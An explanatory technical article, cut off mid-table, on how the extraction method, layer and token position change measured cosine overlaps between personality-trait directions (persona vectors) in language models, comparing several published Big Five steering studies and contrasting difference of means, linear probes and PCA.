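# How extraction method and layer choice change the measured overlap between personality-trait directions in language models

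## What a trait direction is and how overlap is measured

A trait direction, also called a persona vector, is a vector that researchers take to represent a personality trait, such as impoliteness or sycophancy, inside a language model. The vector is a direction in the space of activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text. Shifting the activations along the impoliteness direction while the model writes, which is called steering, increases or decreases the impoliteness of the text. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two trait directions by the cosine of the angle between them.

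Researchers use overlap to predict spillover, a change in one trait caused by an intervention aimed at another. For example, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that the directions for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) are correlated. Before steering, it makes any pair with a cosine above 0.5 perpendicular.

### Layers and token positions

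The models in this literature are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that many of these papers use, the stream holds 3,584 numbers per token and passes through 28 layers. A 300-token answer therefore produces 8,400 vectors, one per token at each layer. Reducing them to a single vector for the answer requires choosing a layer and either selecting one token's vector or combining several.

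Most papers use a layer in the middle of the model or a little later. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, compute directions at every layer and then use one from about halfway through the model. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B. Less commonly, papers combine layers instead of choosing one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) concatenates the vectors from every layer except the last and computes a single cosine on the result.

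Wu and Henriksson compute each direction in three ways, using the mean activation over the prompt, the mean over the response, or the activation at the last prompt token. They use the response mean, as most of the field does. The last prompt token captures the model's state just before it starts to answer, whereas the response mean also contains traces of every word the model went on to write. Some pipelines don't generate a response. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) feeds the model 200 prewritten sentence pairs per trait, matched for length, topic and syntax, and uses the activation at the last token of each sentence.

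### From prompts to a direction

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced the standard pipeline, and later papers reuse it with small changes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) includes the template used to prompt a language model to write the contrastive data, and the template's example is the trait "impolite".

The template specifies five pairs of system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and 40 questions that might bring the trait out without openly requesting it. In the example pair, one prompt begins "Your responses should be impolite or harsh", and the other is an instruction to stay polite and respectful. The target model answers every question under each of the ten prompts, which produces 400 answers. *Neural Transparency* (2025) collected that number from a small Llama model.

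Next, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Neural Transparency* keeps answers above 50 from the trait prompts and below 50 from the opposing ones. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) keeps only answers above 70 or below 30.

The filter is there because models do not always express the trait they are prompted to express. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an "evil" direction from the open model gpt-oss-20b in the ordinary way because it refused to write any evil answers, so one side of the contrast had no examples. Geng and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, where 18 of 54 morally loaded traits yielded fewer than ten usable answers at the harmful pole with a bare trait instruction. When they asked the model to play a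 fictional character known for the trait, the number of such traits fell to zero.

Geng and colleagues' filter lets some errors through. Human annotators agreed with the intended pole on 79% of the answers it kept, found 15% ambiguous and assigned 6% to the opposite pole. If 6% of each set really belongs to the other, and those answers are otherwise typical, the difference between the two means keeps its direction and shrinks only to 88% of its true length.

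The last step is an average and a subtraction. Write h for the activation of one answer at the chosen layer, averaged over its tokens. Then

v(impolite) = mean of h over the impolite answers − mean of h over the polite answers.

This is the difference of means. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and adds that it does not recover a meaningful direction without filtering.

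The subtraction is needed because raw activations all look alike. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.75 between random pairs of text activations from the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both text and images. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels whatever constant part produces that resemblance, because both means contain it. The resulting vector still includes every average difference between the two sets, even those that have little to do with the trait. If the impolite answers are also shorter, for example, the vector includes length as well.

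### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The overlap between two trait directions is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction) and ignores the vectors' lengths. Suppose a toy model has a three-number residual stream, with "impolite" at (3, 4, 0) and "sarcastic" at (3, 0, 4). The dot product is 9 and both lengths are 5, so the overlap is 9/25 = 0.36. Steering ten units in the impolite direction therefore also moves the activation 3.6 units in the sarcastic direction, which is a geometric reason to expect that steering toward one trait will affect the other.

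The usual way to judge whether a cosine of 0.36 is large is to compare it with the cosine between two random directions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the typical size of that cosine. Rotating the space so that one of the two random unit vectors lies along the first axis makes the cosine equal to the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, 1/d. The cosine therefore averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.017 for d = 3,584. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the full distribution and sets its significance threshold at three standard deviations, which would be 0.05 here. Almost any published overlap between traits is significant by that standard.

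The symmetry assumption fails for real activations, which vary far more along a few directions than along the rest, and those few directions dominate the cosine. Multiplying the first coordinate of the toy vectors by ten gives (30, 4, 0) and (30, 0, 4), and raises the overlap from 0.36 to 0.98, even though the difference between the two vectors is unchanged. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) makes the same point about word embeddings, where high-variance directions can make vectors look more similar than their meanings are and can hide real differences in other directions.

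The participation ratio puts a number on this unevenness. Take the covariance matrix of a set of vectors, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on (the variances along its principal axes), and compute

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is k, so a single nonzero eigenvalue gives a PR of 1. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give a PR of 36/18 = 2, which means the set has an effective dimension of about two even though it spans three dimensions.

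The ratio also corrects the chance level. For two independent random vectors with this covariance, centred on zero, the expected squared dot product is Σλ² and the expected squared length of each is Σλ. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√PR, which falls back to 1/√d only when all the eigenvalues are equal. This is also the relevant comparison for a difference of means. If a trait prompt had no effect at all, the two sets of answers would be random samples from the same pool, and the difference between their means would be a random vector with the pool's own covariance. (Baselines with shuffled labels, which a later section covers, rest on this.)

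How much higher the corrected bar sits depends heavily on the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured what individual layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream and found that the additions cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between additions from different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice 1/√d. That is a mild case. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, drew random directions with the covariance of each model's actual residual stream, as part of a study of refusal and moral judgment:

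| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | Participation ratio | Participation ratio after rescaling each coordinate | 95th-percentile cosine of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 | 0.995 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 94 | 0.26 |

Even in OLMo-3, which has the lowest threshold of the three models, two directions need a cosine above 0.26 to be distinguishable from an unrelated pair. In Qwen the threshold is so high that no pair could exceed it, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the test no longer works there. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before any other computation fixes the problem.

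The chance level is not 0.995 for every measurement on Qwen, because the outsized coordinates matter at some token positions and hardly at all at others. At the control token that ends the prompt, Reblitz-Richardson's 95th percentiles for the same three models lie between 0.41 and 0.51. The chance level also depends on which population the random directions come from. *SteerCheck* (2026) draws some of its baselines from the top eight principal components of the activations, where two random directions typically have a cosine of 1/√8, or 0.35. So 0.017 is too low a chance level, and no single value is right for every measurement.

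### Signs and trait-by-trait matrices

The sign of an overlap depends on which end of the trait the researcher treats as positive. Swapping the two sets of answers reverses the sign of the difference of means, and therefore the sign of its cosine with any other direction. For example, *Persona Non Grata* negates the high-conscientiousness direction to produce a persona low in conscientiousness.

Reversing a single trait can greatly change an average over several traits. Suppose that openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness all overlap at 0.3, and that each overlaps with neuroticism at −0.3. The mean over the ten pairs is 0.06. If we replace neuroticism with its reverse, emotional stability, four of the ten cosines change sign and the mean becomes 0.3, even though the model is the same. A mean overlap is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which end of each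 trait it treats as positive. Absolute or squared cosines do not have this problem.

Researchers comparing many traits arrange the overlaps in a trait-by-trait matrix. The matrix is symmetric with ones on the diagonal, so n traits give n(n − 1)/2 distinct overlaps. Geng and colleagues built one for 385 traits, or 73,920 pairs, in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured overlap as the Pearson correlation across the directions' 3,584 coordinates, and cosine similarity gave practically identical results. They built a second matrix from people's ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters, in which two traits are close if the same characters score high on both.

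The Mantel correlation between the two matrices, which is the ordinary correlation between their corresponding entries above the diagonal, was 0.765. The standard significance test does not apply because each trait contributes to 384 entries, so the entries are not independent. The Mantel test instead shuffles the trait labels of one matrix, rows and columns together, and recomputes the correlation thousands of times. The shuffled matrices gave correlations around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0037.

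That is strong evidence that the pattern of overlaps in this model resembles the human one, but it is not evidence about the size of the overlaps. A correlation does not change when a constant is added to one side, so a matrix with overlaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and another with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 have a Mantel correlation of exactly 1. If some feature of the prompts raised every overlap by 0.4, the Mantel correlation would stay the same.

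Researchers also apply the participation ratio to a set of trait directions, where it gives the number of dimensions that the traits effectively fill. Geng and colleagues report a ratio of 5.16 for their 385 traits, with 36.6% of the variance along a single axis. For directions of equal length centred on zero, that ratio implies a typical overlap of about 0.44 in absolute size. The mean overlap they report is only 0.003 because positive and negative values cancel, as one would expect when the naming of the poles is arbitrary. Geng and colleagues take the near-zero mean as ruling out domination by a common mean direction. Strictly, it does, but it does not rule out a shared component that points toward one pole in half of the traits and away from it in the other half, since the resulting overlaps would also cancel.

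An overlap of 0.44 between two traits therefore depends on the prompts, the judge's cut-off, the layer, the token positions and the formula, as well as on the model. Published figures for similar traits already conflict. It is unclear whether a given figure would hold under another method, layer or prompt set, and there is some reason to doubt it even when the method is nominally the same. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which studies how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what drove its answer, used difference of means to build the same direction twice, from two kinds of contrastive data. The two versions had a cosine of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B, and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B.

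## Published overlap figures and the procedures behind them

Papers on the Big Five disagree about whether the trait directions are independent. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its directions as approximately orthogonal. *Persona Non Grata* calls its directions weakly correlated on average, and *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, finds them nearly orthogonal. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* concludes that its directions are neither orthogonal nor independent. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) treats these findings as conflicting, citing Feng and colleagues on one side and the *Activation-Space Personality Steering* group on the other.

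The papers report fairly similar cosines but summarise them differently, which explains most of their disagreement. At least one conflict remains, about extraversion and conscientiousness, and the studies differ in too many respects to tell what causes it.

### How each study built its directions

| Study | Model | Contrastive data | Layer | Token position | Later processing | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
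| *Activation-Space Personality Steering* | One of five, unnamed | 5,000 high-trait and 5,000 low-trait texts per trait, from BIG5-CHAT | Weighted sum over layers | Last token | Standardising per trait and layer; projection onto principal components | Cosines from −0.55 to 0.68 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Answers under five opposing pairs of system prompts per pole | 20 of 28 | Whole response | None | "Approximately orthogonal"; cosines of 0.75 and −0.71 among those listed |
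| *Persona Non Grata* | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B | 200 matched high/low sentence pairs per trait | Cosines averaged over 17 to 33 layers | Last token | Scaling to unit length | Mean cosine from 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Workshop paper | Three model families | Big Five, Myers-Briggs and an ad hoc trait set | – | – | – | Effective rank of 97–99%, and 85% for the ad hoc set |

The first three studies all use difference of means and contrast a trait with its opposite rather than with neutral text, but they otherwise have little in common.

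*Activation-Space Personality Steering* has the longest pipeline. It uses BIG5-CHAT, a public dataset of texts labelled high or low on one of the Big Five traits. At each layer, the pipeline standardises a trait's high and low activations together, takes the difference between their means and scales it to length 1. It then adds up the resulting directions across layers, giving more weight to layers that separate high from low texts well. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, reuses these layer-weighted directions.

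Two of these steps make the cosines hard to interpret. Standardising divides each coordinate of a trait's direction by its standard deviation in the texts for that trait, so the directions for two traits can end up in different units. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 in the extraversion texts and 1 in the openness texts, the same raw difference counts half as much for extraversion as for openness. The layer weights also differ by trait, so one direction may come mainly from layer 12 and another from layer 20. Their cosine therefore doesn't measure the overlap at any one layer, and summing over layers can itself raise the cosine, as the section on layers explains.

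The pipeline ends by projecting the five directions onto their leading principal components, another step that can raise cosines. The paper doesn't state whether its cosines come from before or after this projection, but the projection didn't affect the published values. Five vectors in fewer than five dimensions are linearly dependent, so their cosine matrix would have a determinant of zero, whereas the published matrix has a determinant of 0.18. The group either computed the cosines before the projection or kept all five dimensions, which would have left the cosines unchanged.

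It is less certain which model the published cosines come from. For four of its five models, the paper reports the share of variance among the five directions that the top three components capture. This share is 93.4% for Qwen-14B and about 96% for Llama-3-8B and two Mistral models. If the directions have equal lengths, the published cosines imply a share of 93%, which suggests they come from Qwen-14B rather than Llama-3-8B, the paper's main model. However, unequal lengths could also explain the difference from Llama's 96%.

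Feng and colleagues follow the standard pipeline from *Persona Vectors* but extract ten directions, one for each end of the five traits. Openness, for example, is split into "inventive" and "consistent", and conscientiousness into "dependable" and "careless". They use layer 20 because steering worked best there among the five layers they tried.

Feng and colleagues use prompts that make the two ends of a trait close to mirror images. In their example for "consistent", they ask for traditional and established methods in one system prompt and innovative and unconventional ones in its counterpart, which is more or less a prompt for "inventive". They take the strong negative cosines between opposite poles as confirmation that the poles are antithetical, but the prompts would produce much of that result anyway.

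*Persona Non Grata* computes a separate direction at every layer in a middle range, for example layers 8 to 24 of 32 in Llama. It then computes the trait-by-trait matrix at each layer and averages the matrices. This average is a different quantity from the cosine between two directions that already combine several layers.

### Signed and absolute averages

Two of the papers print complete matrices for the Big Five, which gives five sets of ten cosines. The last three rows are computed from the published values.

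| Pair | *Activation-Space Personality Steering* | *Persona Non Grata*, Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–openness | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Agreeableness–openness | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness–openness | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Agreeableness–conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
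| Agreeableness–extraversion | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness–extraversion | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Neuroticism–agreeableness | −0.55 | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.29 |
| Neuroticism–conscientiousness | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.47 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Neuroticism–extraversion | −0.46 | −0.39 | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.51 |
| Neuroticism–openness | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
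| **Signed mean** | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| **Absolute mean** | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| **Participation ratio (out of 5)** | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

In the first column, the six positive cosines add up to 2.005 and the four negative ones to −1.900, so the mean over the ten pairs is 0.01. The mean absolute cosine is 0.39, so a reader who saw only the signed mean would wrongly conclude that the traits were independent. All four negative values involve neuroticism, the only one of the five traits named after its undesirable end. Reversing its direction to represent emotional stability would raise the signed mean to 0.39.

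The participation ratio avoids this problem because it depends only on squared cosines. The eigenvalues of a cosine matrix add up to the number of traits, here 5, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal contributes 5 to that sum. The ten squared cosines add up to 1.80, and each appears twice, so

PR = 5² / (5 + 2 × 1.80) = 25 / 8.60 = 2.9.

*Persona Non Grata* calls traits "weakly correlated" based on signed mean cosines of about 0.09 for Llama and 0.08 for Gemma. It also reports a standard deviation of 0.325 for the Llama cosines, so their root-mean-square size is √(0.09² + 0.325²) = 0.34. The paper uses the weak average correlation as part of its case for steering with several trait directions added together. Overlaps of 0.3 to 0.5 are much weaker support for this.

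The signed mean also ranks the two Qwen models in the wrong order. *Persona Non Grata* cites signed means of 0.215 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.146 for Qwen3.5-27B as evidence that traits are more entangled in the Qwen models than in the other two. The absolute means support that conclusion, but they are higher for the 27B model (0.47) than for the 9B model (0.38), and the participation ratios also indicate more entanglement in the 27B model. Its signed mean is smaller only because its overlaps with neuroticism are more strongly negative.

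In the matrix from *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, neuroticism has the largest average absolute overlap with the other traits, 0.475. The paper calls it the "most separated axis" in every model because it correlates negatively with other traits, but two directions with an overlap of −0.5 are no more independent than two with an overlap of 0.5.

The sign of an overlap can also affect which directions a paper modifies. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* makes pairs of directions perpendicular when their overlap is above 0.5. Read literally, this rule applies only to extraversion and openness, at 0.68. It excludes agreeableness and neuroticism, at −0.55, although the same pair would qualify if neuroticism were reversed and called "emotional stability", because the overlap would then be 0.55.

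### Ten poles and the word "orthogonal"

A signed mean is even less informative for a set that includes both poles of every trait, like the one Feng and colleagues use. Suppose opposite poles point in exactly opposite directions, and two traits overlap by c. The four cosines between their poles are then c, −c, −c and c, which add up to zero. Five traits have ten poles, which form 45 pairs. The five pairs of opposites have a cosine of −1 each, and the other 40 cosines cancel out. The mean is therefore −5/45, or about −0.11, whether the five traits are perpendicular or nearly identical.

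Feng and colleagues report individual cosines rather than a mean, and several are large: 0.751 for "calm" and "dependable", 0.635 for "outgoing" and "careless", 0.601 for "nervous" and "careless", and −0.714 for "calm" and "careless". A cosine of 0.751 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees, so 56% of the squared length of one unit vector lies along the other. Other pairs fit the word "orthogonal" better. "Inventive", for instance, has little correlation with "nervous" or "careless".

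Feng and colleagues attribute the large values to associations in the training text, such as the stereotype that calm people are reliable. They also argue that steering remains well targeted despite these values, but that is a separate claim about behaviour, covered in a later section. "Approximately orthogonal" doesn't fit the geometry, because some of the listed cosines are as large as the largest in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, which describes its own directions as dependent.

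### Effective rank

The workshop paper summarises a set of directions by its effective rank, the number of dimensions the set fills, as a percentage of the maximum. It reports 97–99% for the Big Five and for Myers-Briggs, which describes personality by four either-or preferences, and 85% for an ad hoc collection of traits. It concludes that independence depends mainly on the design of the trait framework, not the model.

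Effective rank has several definitions, and they give very different percentages for the same directions. The participation ratio is one of them. Another common one takes the singular values of the stacked directions, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues used above, and divides them by their sum to get shares p. The effective rank is then exp(−Σ p ln p). The same formula also works with shares of the eigenvalues themselves. For the matrix in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the results are:

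| Definition | Effective rank | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.9 | 58% |
| Entropy of eigenvalues | 3.6 | 73% |
| Entropy of singular values | 4.6 | 92% |

These are the same five directions, with an average absolute overlap of 0.39. A reader can't convert 97–99% into a cosine without knowing which definition was used. If all five traits overlapped equally, 97–99% would mean cosines of 0.05 to 0.09 under the participation ratio and 0.16 to 0.29 under the entropy of singular values. Only the lower range is small enough to call "nearly orthogonal".

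The number of traits also matters, because a larger set scores lower at the same overlap. If every pair has a cosine of 0.3, the participation ratio is 74% of its maximum for five traits but only 37% for twenty. So a gap between 85% and 97–99% is evidence about framework design only if the sets are of similar size or the comparison adjusts for size. Psychologists' frameworks may still produce more independent directions, because psychologists try to choose dimensions that overlap little in people, whereas an ad hoc list can easily include near-synonyms.

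### Agreement between models

*Persona Non Grata* claims that average overlap is low and, more strongly, that the pattern of overlaps is the same in every model. It correlates each model's ten cosines with those of every other model and finds correlations between 0.898 and 0.986, all with p < 0.001.

Much of this agreement arises because the trait is labeled neuroticism rather than emotional stability. In each model, overlaps are mostly negative for pairs that include neuroticism and positive for the rest. Two lists that share such a split will correlate strongly even if their values differ within each group. A template with just two values, one for pairs that include neuroticism and one for the rest, correlates with the four matrices at between 0.83 and 0.98. If we reverse the neuroticism direction in every model so that it represents emotional stability, the correlations between models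 fall to between 0.49 and 0.90. The correlation between Llama and Qwen3.5-9B drops the most, from 0.926 to 0.49.

The renaming also lowers the correlation between the matrix from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* and the Llama matrix from *Persona Non Grata*, from 0.90 to 0.33.

The p-values are also too small because their calculation assumes that the ten cosines are independent. A Mantel test would avoid this assumption, but five trait labels have only 120 possible orders, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

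The signs of the overlaps are still consistent across two papers, several models and two kinds of text. Of the 20 overlaps with neuroticism in the five matrices, 19 are negative, and after the renaming 49 of all 50 cosines are positive. This suggests that the directions share a component pointing toward the socially desirable end of each trait. That component may not be part of the models' representation of personality. In both datasets, texts that show the desirable end of a trait may also be more helpful or better organised, and difference of means would pick that up as well.

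### Differences with no single cause

*Persona Non Grata* uses the same sentences and procedure for all four of its models, although the range of layers shifts slightly with model depth. Its results therefore show roughly how much the overlap depends on the model. The absolute mean runs from 0.24 in Gemma to 0.47 in Qwen3.5-27B. The 0.39 from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* falls well between those values, so the longer pipeline isn't needed to explain it, although the pipeline may still have affected it.

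Individual pairs differ more between the papers. The overlap between neuroticism and agreeableness is −0.55 in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, but no more than 0.29 in absolute value in any of the four models in *Persona Non Grata*. Both papers use the difference of means between opposite poles at the last token, so those choices don't explain the difference. The papers also differ in the source of their texts, standardisation, treatment of layers and probably the model, any of which could explain it.

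The comparison with Feng and colleagues is harder still, because they also average over the response instead of using the last token, and their texts are the model's own answers. Their results at least agree with the others on the sign of the overlap between neuroticism and conscientiousness. They measure essentially the same relation three times, as calm–dependable, calm–careless and nervous–careless. Expressed as neuroticism against conscientiousness, the values are −0.75, −0.71 and −0.60, compared with −0.30 to −0.50 in the five matrices. The three measurements use the same model, layer and pipeline, so their spread of 0.15 reflects only which ends of the two traits the researchers compared.

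The published overlaps between extraversion and conscientiousness differ in sign. Feng and colleagues report 0.635 for outgoing and careless. If careless is roughly the reverse of dependable, extraversion and conscientiousness overlap by about −0.6 in their model. The other five values for this pair range from 0.04 to 0.50. Feng and colleagues suggest that training text links outgoing people with impulsiveness and inattention to detail, but other models would presumably have learned the same stereotype. Their system prompts might also have led the model to write in a loose, chatty style for both traits. An average over the whole response would capture that style, but the last token of a matched sentence might not. Separating these explanations would require running both procedures on the same model and changing one step at a time.

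## Difference of means, linear probes and PCA on the same activations

Changing only the formula that turns activations into a direction can move an overlap from 0.9 to 0.1, even with the same model, texts, layer and token position. A simple statistical model of the activations shows how. Suppose the average activations of the trait answers and the contrast answers differ by a vector δ, and both sets vary around their averages with the same covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate within a set, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. This variation comes from everything except the trait, such as topic and length.

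The difference of means returns δ, plus an error that shrinks as the number of answers grows. It takes no account of Σ.

Training a linear probe means finding weights w that make the score w · h separate the two sets as cleanly as possible. An idealised probe, the linear discriminant, maximises the gap between the sets' average scores relative to the spread of scores within each set. The solution is

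w = Σ⁻¹δ.

When Σ is diagonal, this divides each coordinate of δ by that coordinate's variance. A coordinate that varies widely from answer to answer is weak evidence about the trait, so it gets little weight even if the trait shifts it a lot.

Take two traits with mean shifts δ₁ = (3, 1, 0) and δ₂ = (3, 0, 1). By difference of means, the dot product is 9 and both squared lengths are 10, so the overlap is 0.9. If the three variances are 9, 1 and 1, dividing the shifts by them gives the probes (1/3, 1, 0) and (1/3, 0, 1), whose overlap is (1/9)/(10/9) = 0.1. If the variances are 1, 9 and 9, the probes are (3, 1/9, 0) and (3, 0, 1/9), and the overlap is 0.999. Probes give a lower overlap than difference of means when the traits share the noisy coordinates, and a higher one when the noisy coordinates are those that distinguish the traits.

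Probes can also produce overlap between traits that have none. Let δ₁ = (1, 0) and δ₂ = (0, 1), and let each coordinate have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.5 between them. The probes then point along (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), with an overlap of −0.8. The first trait doesn't change the second coordinate, but its probe subtracts half of that coordinate because the noise in the two coordinates is correlated, so the subtraction reduces the noise in the score.

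*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses two terms from neuroimaging for this distinction. The difference of means is a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A probe is a "filter", the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. The filters for two traits can overlap little even if the traits move activations in similar directions.

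### Trained probes and their penalties

Real probes only approximate Σ⁻¹δ. Most are logistic regressions, which fit the probability that an answer belongs to the trait set. If both sets are Gaussian with the same covariance, a logistic probe with unlimited data finds the same direction as the linear discriminant. But the residual stream usually has more dimensions than the dataset has answers, in which case some direction separates the training answers perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that a logistic probe then tends toward the maximum-margin direction as the penalty on large weights goes to zero. That direction leaves the widest gap between the closest answers of the two sets, so the borderline answers determine it.

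Stopping training early can keep a logistic probe's direction close to the difference of means, δ. Im and Li (2025) show in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that if the weights start at zero and the two sets are the same size, the first step of gradient descent is exactly parallel to δ. Later steps move away from it, so how close the probe's direction is to δ depends on the number of steps and the penalty.

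For ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty α times the squared length of w, the dependence has an exact form. With n answers labelled 0 or 1, the direction is

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where λ = α/n.

A small λ gives the linear discriminant and a very large one gives the difference of means. In the example with variances 9, 1 and 1, the overlap rises steadily with λ:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 3.7 (the average variance) | 10 | Very large |
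|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Whether a given λ is small depends on the scale of the activations, which differs enormously between models. At roughly the same relative depth, Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A λ of 1 is therefore a hundred times the average variance in Llama, and the resulting direction is close to the difference of means except in any coordinates with unusually large variance. In Gemma, the same λ is less than a thousandth of the average variance and has little effect on most coordinates. A researcher who uses the same default λ on both models is in effect using two different extraction methods, and may mistake the result for a difference between the models.

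Sadeghi and Becker used this family of directions to test whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for steering. They studied truthfulness and sentiment rather than personality, and compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means did, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for the probe matched those used for steering.

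### Rescaled coordinates and the choice of inner product

A cosine depends on an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors. The ordinary rule multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, which treats every coordinate as equally important. A more general rule is uᵀMv, where the matrix M sets the weights. The overlap between two discriminant probes is the overlap between δ₁ and δ₂ with M = Σ⁻². Between the two methods lies M = Σ⁻¹, which amounts to whitening, or rescaling the space until the within-set variance is the same in every direction:

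| Variances | Difference of means (M = I) | Whitened (M = Σ⁻¹) | Probe (M = Σ⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1, 9, 9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

With variances 9, 1 and 1, steering toward the first trait by adding δ₁ to an activation raises that trait's probe score by 2 and the second trait's by 1. The whitened figure matches this ratio of one half, unlike 0.9 or 0.1.

Whitening is also the only one of the three methods whose overlap stays the same when coordinates are rescaled. For the toy vectors for "impolite" and "sarcastic", (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), all three methods give an overlap of 0.36 if every coordinate has the same variance. Stretching the first coordinate of the activations by ten multiplies that coordinate of a difference of means by ten but divides the probe's weight on it by ten. The overlap rises to 0.98 by difference of means and falls to 0.006 by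 probe, while the whitened overlap stays at 0.36. Models with a few outsized coordinates, such as Qwen2.5-7B, resemble the stretched example. If two traits both shift such a coordinate, even slightly, difference of means will give them a high overlap and a lightly penalised probe will give them a low one.

It is not obvious which inner product suits a language model. Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product" in 2024, which Sadeghi and Becker describe as relating the representations used for probing to those used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker also show that probing and steering directions differ under the ordinary inner product, which nearly all published overlaps between traits use. A practical drawback of whitening is that it requires an estimate of Σ, which has millions of entries. With few answers, the estimate has no inverse unless the researcher adds a penalty.

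Researchers often standardise activations before training a probe. The probe's weights then apply to the standardised coordinates, and converting them back requires dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) makes this conversion before computing any cosines. For a difference of means on standardised data, each coordinate must be multiplied by its standard deviation instead. Converting the probe's weights correctly doesn't remove every effect of standardising, because the regularisation penalty was applied to the standardised weights.

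Standardising separately for each trait, as *Activation-Space Personality Steering* does, doesn't correspond to any inner product. Suppose two traits have the same difference of means, (1, 1), but the standard deviations are 2 and 1 in the first trait's texts and 1 and 2 in the second's. The standardised directions are then (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), and their cosine is 0.8, although identical directions should have a cosine of 1 under any inner product.

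### What PCA returns

PCA finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, with little or no use of the trait labels. Whether that axis is related to the trait depends on which vectors the researcher includes and what the researcher subtracts from them first.

Suppose the data come in pairs, one trait answer and one contrast answer to the same question. The difference within each pair is δ plus a remainder that varies from pair to pair. Call the covariance of these remainders S, and the covariance of the pairs' midpoints T. The midpoints vary mostly because the questions do. PCA returns the top eigenvector of one of these matrices:

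| Input to PCA | Matrix |
|---|---|
| Pair differences, not centred | δδᵀ + S |
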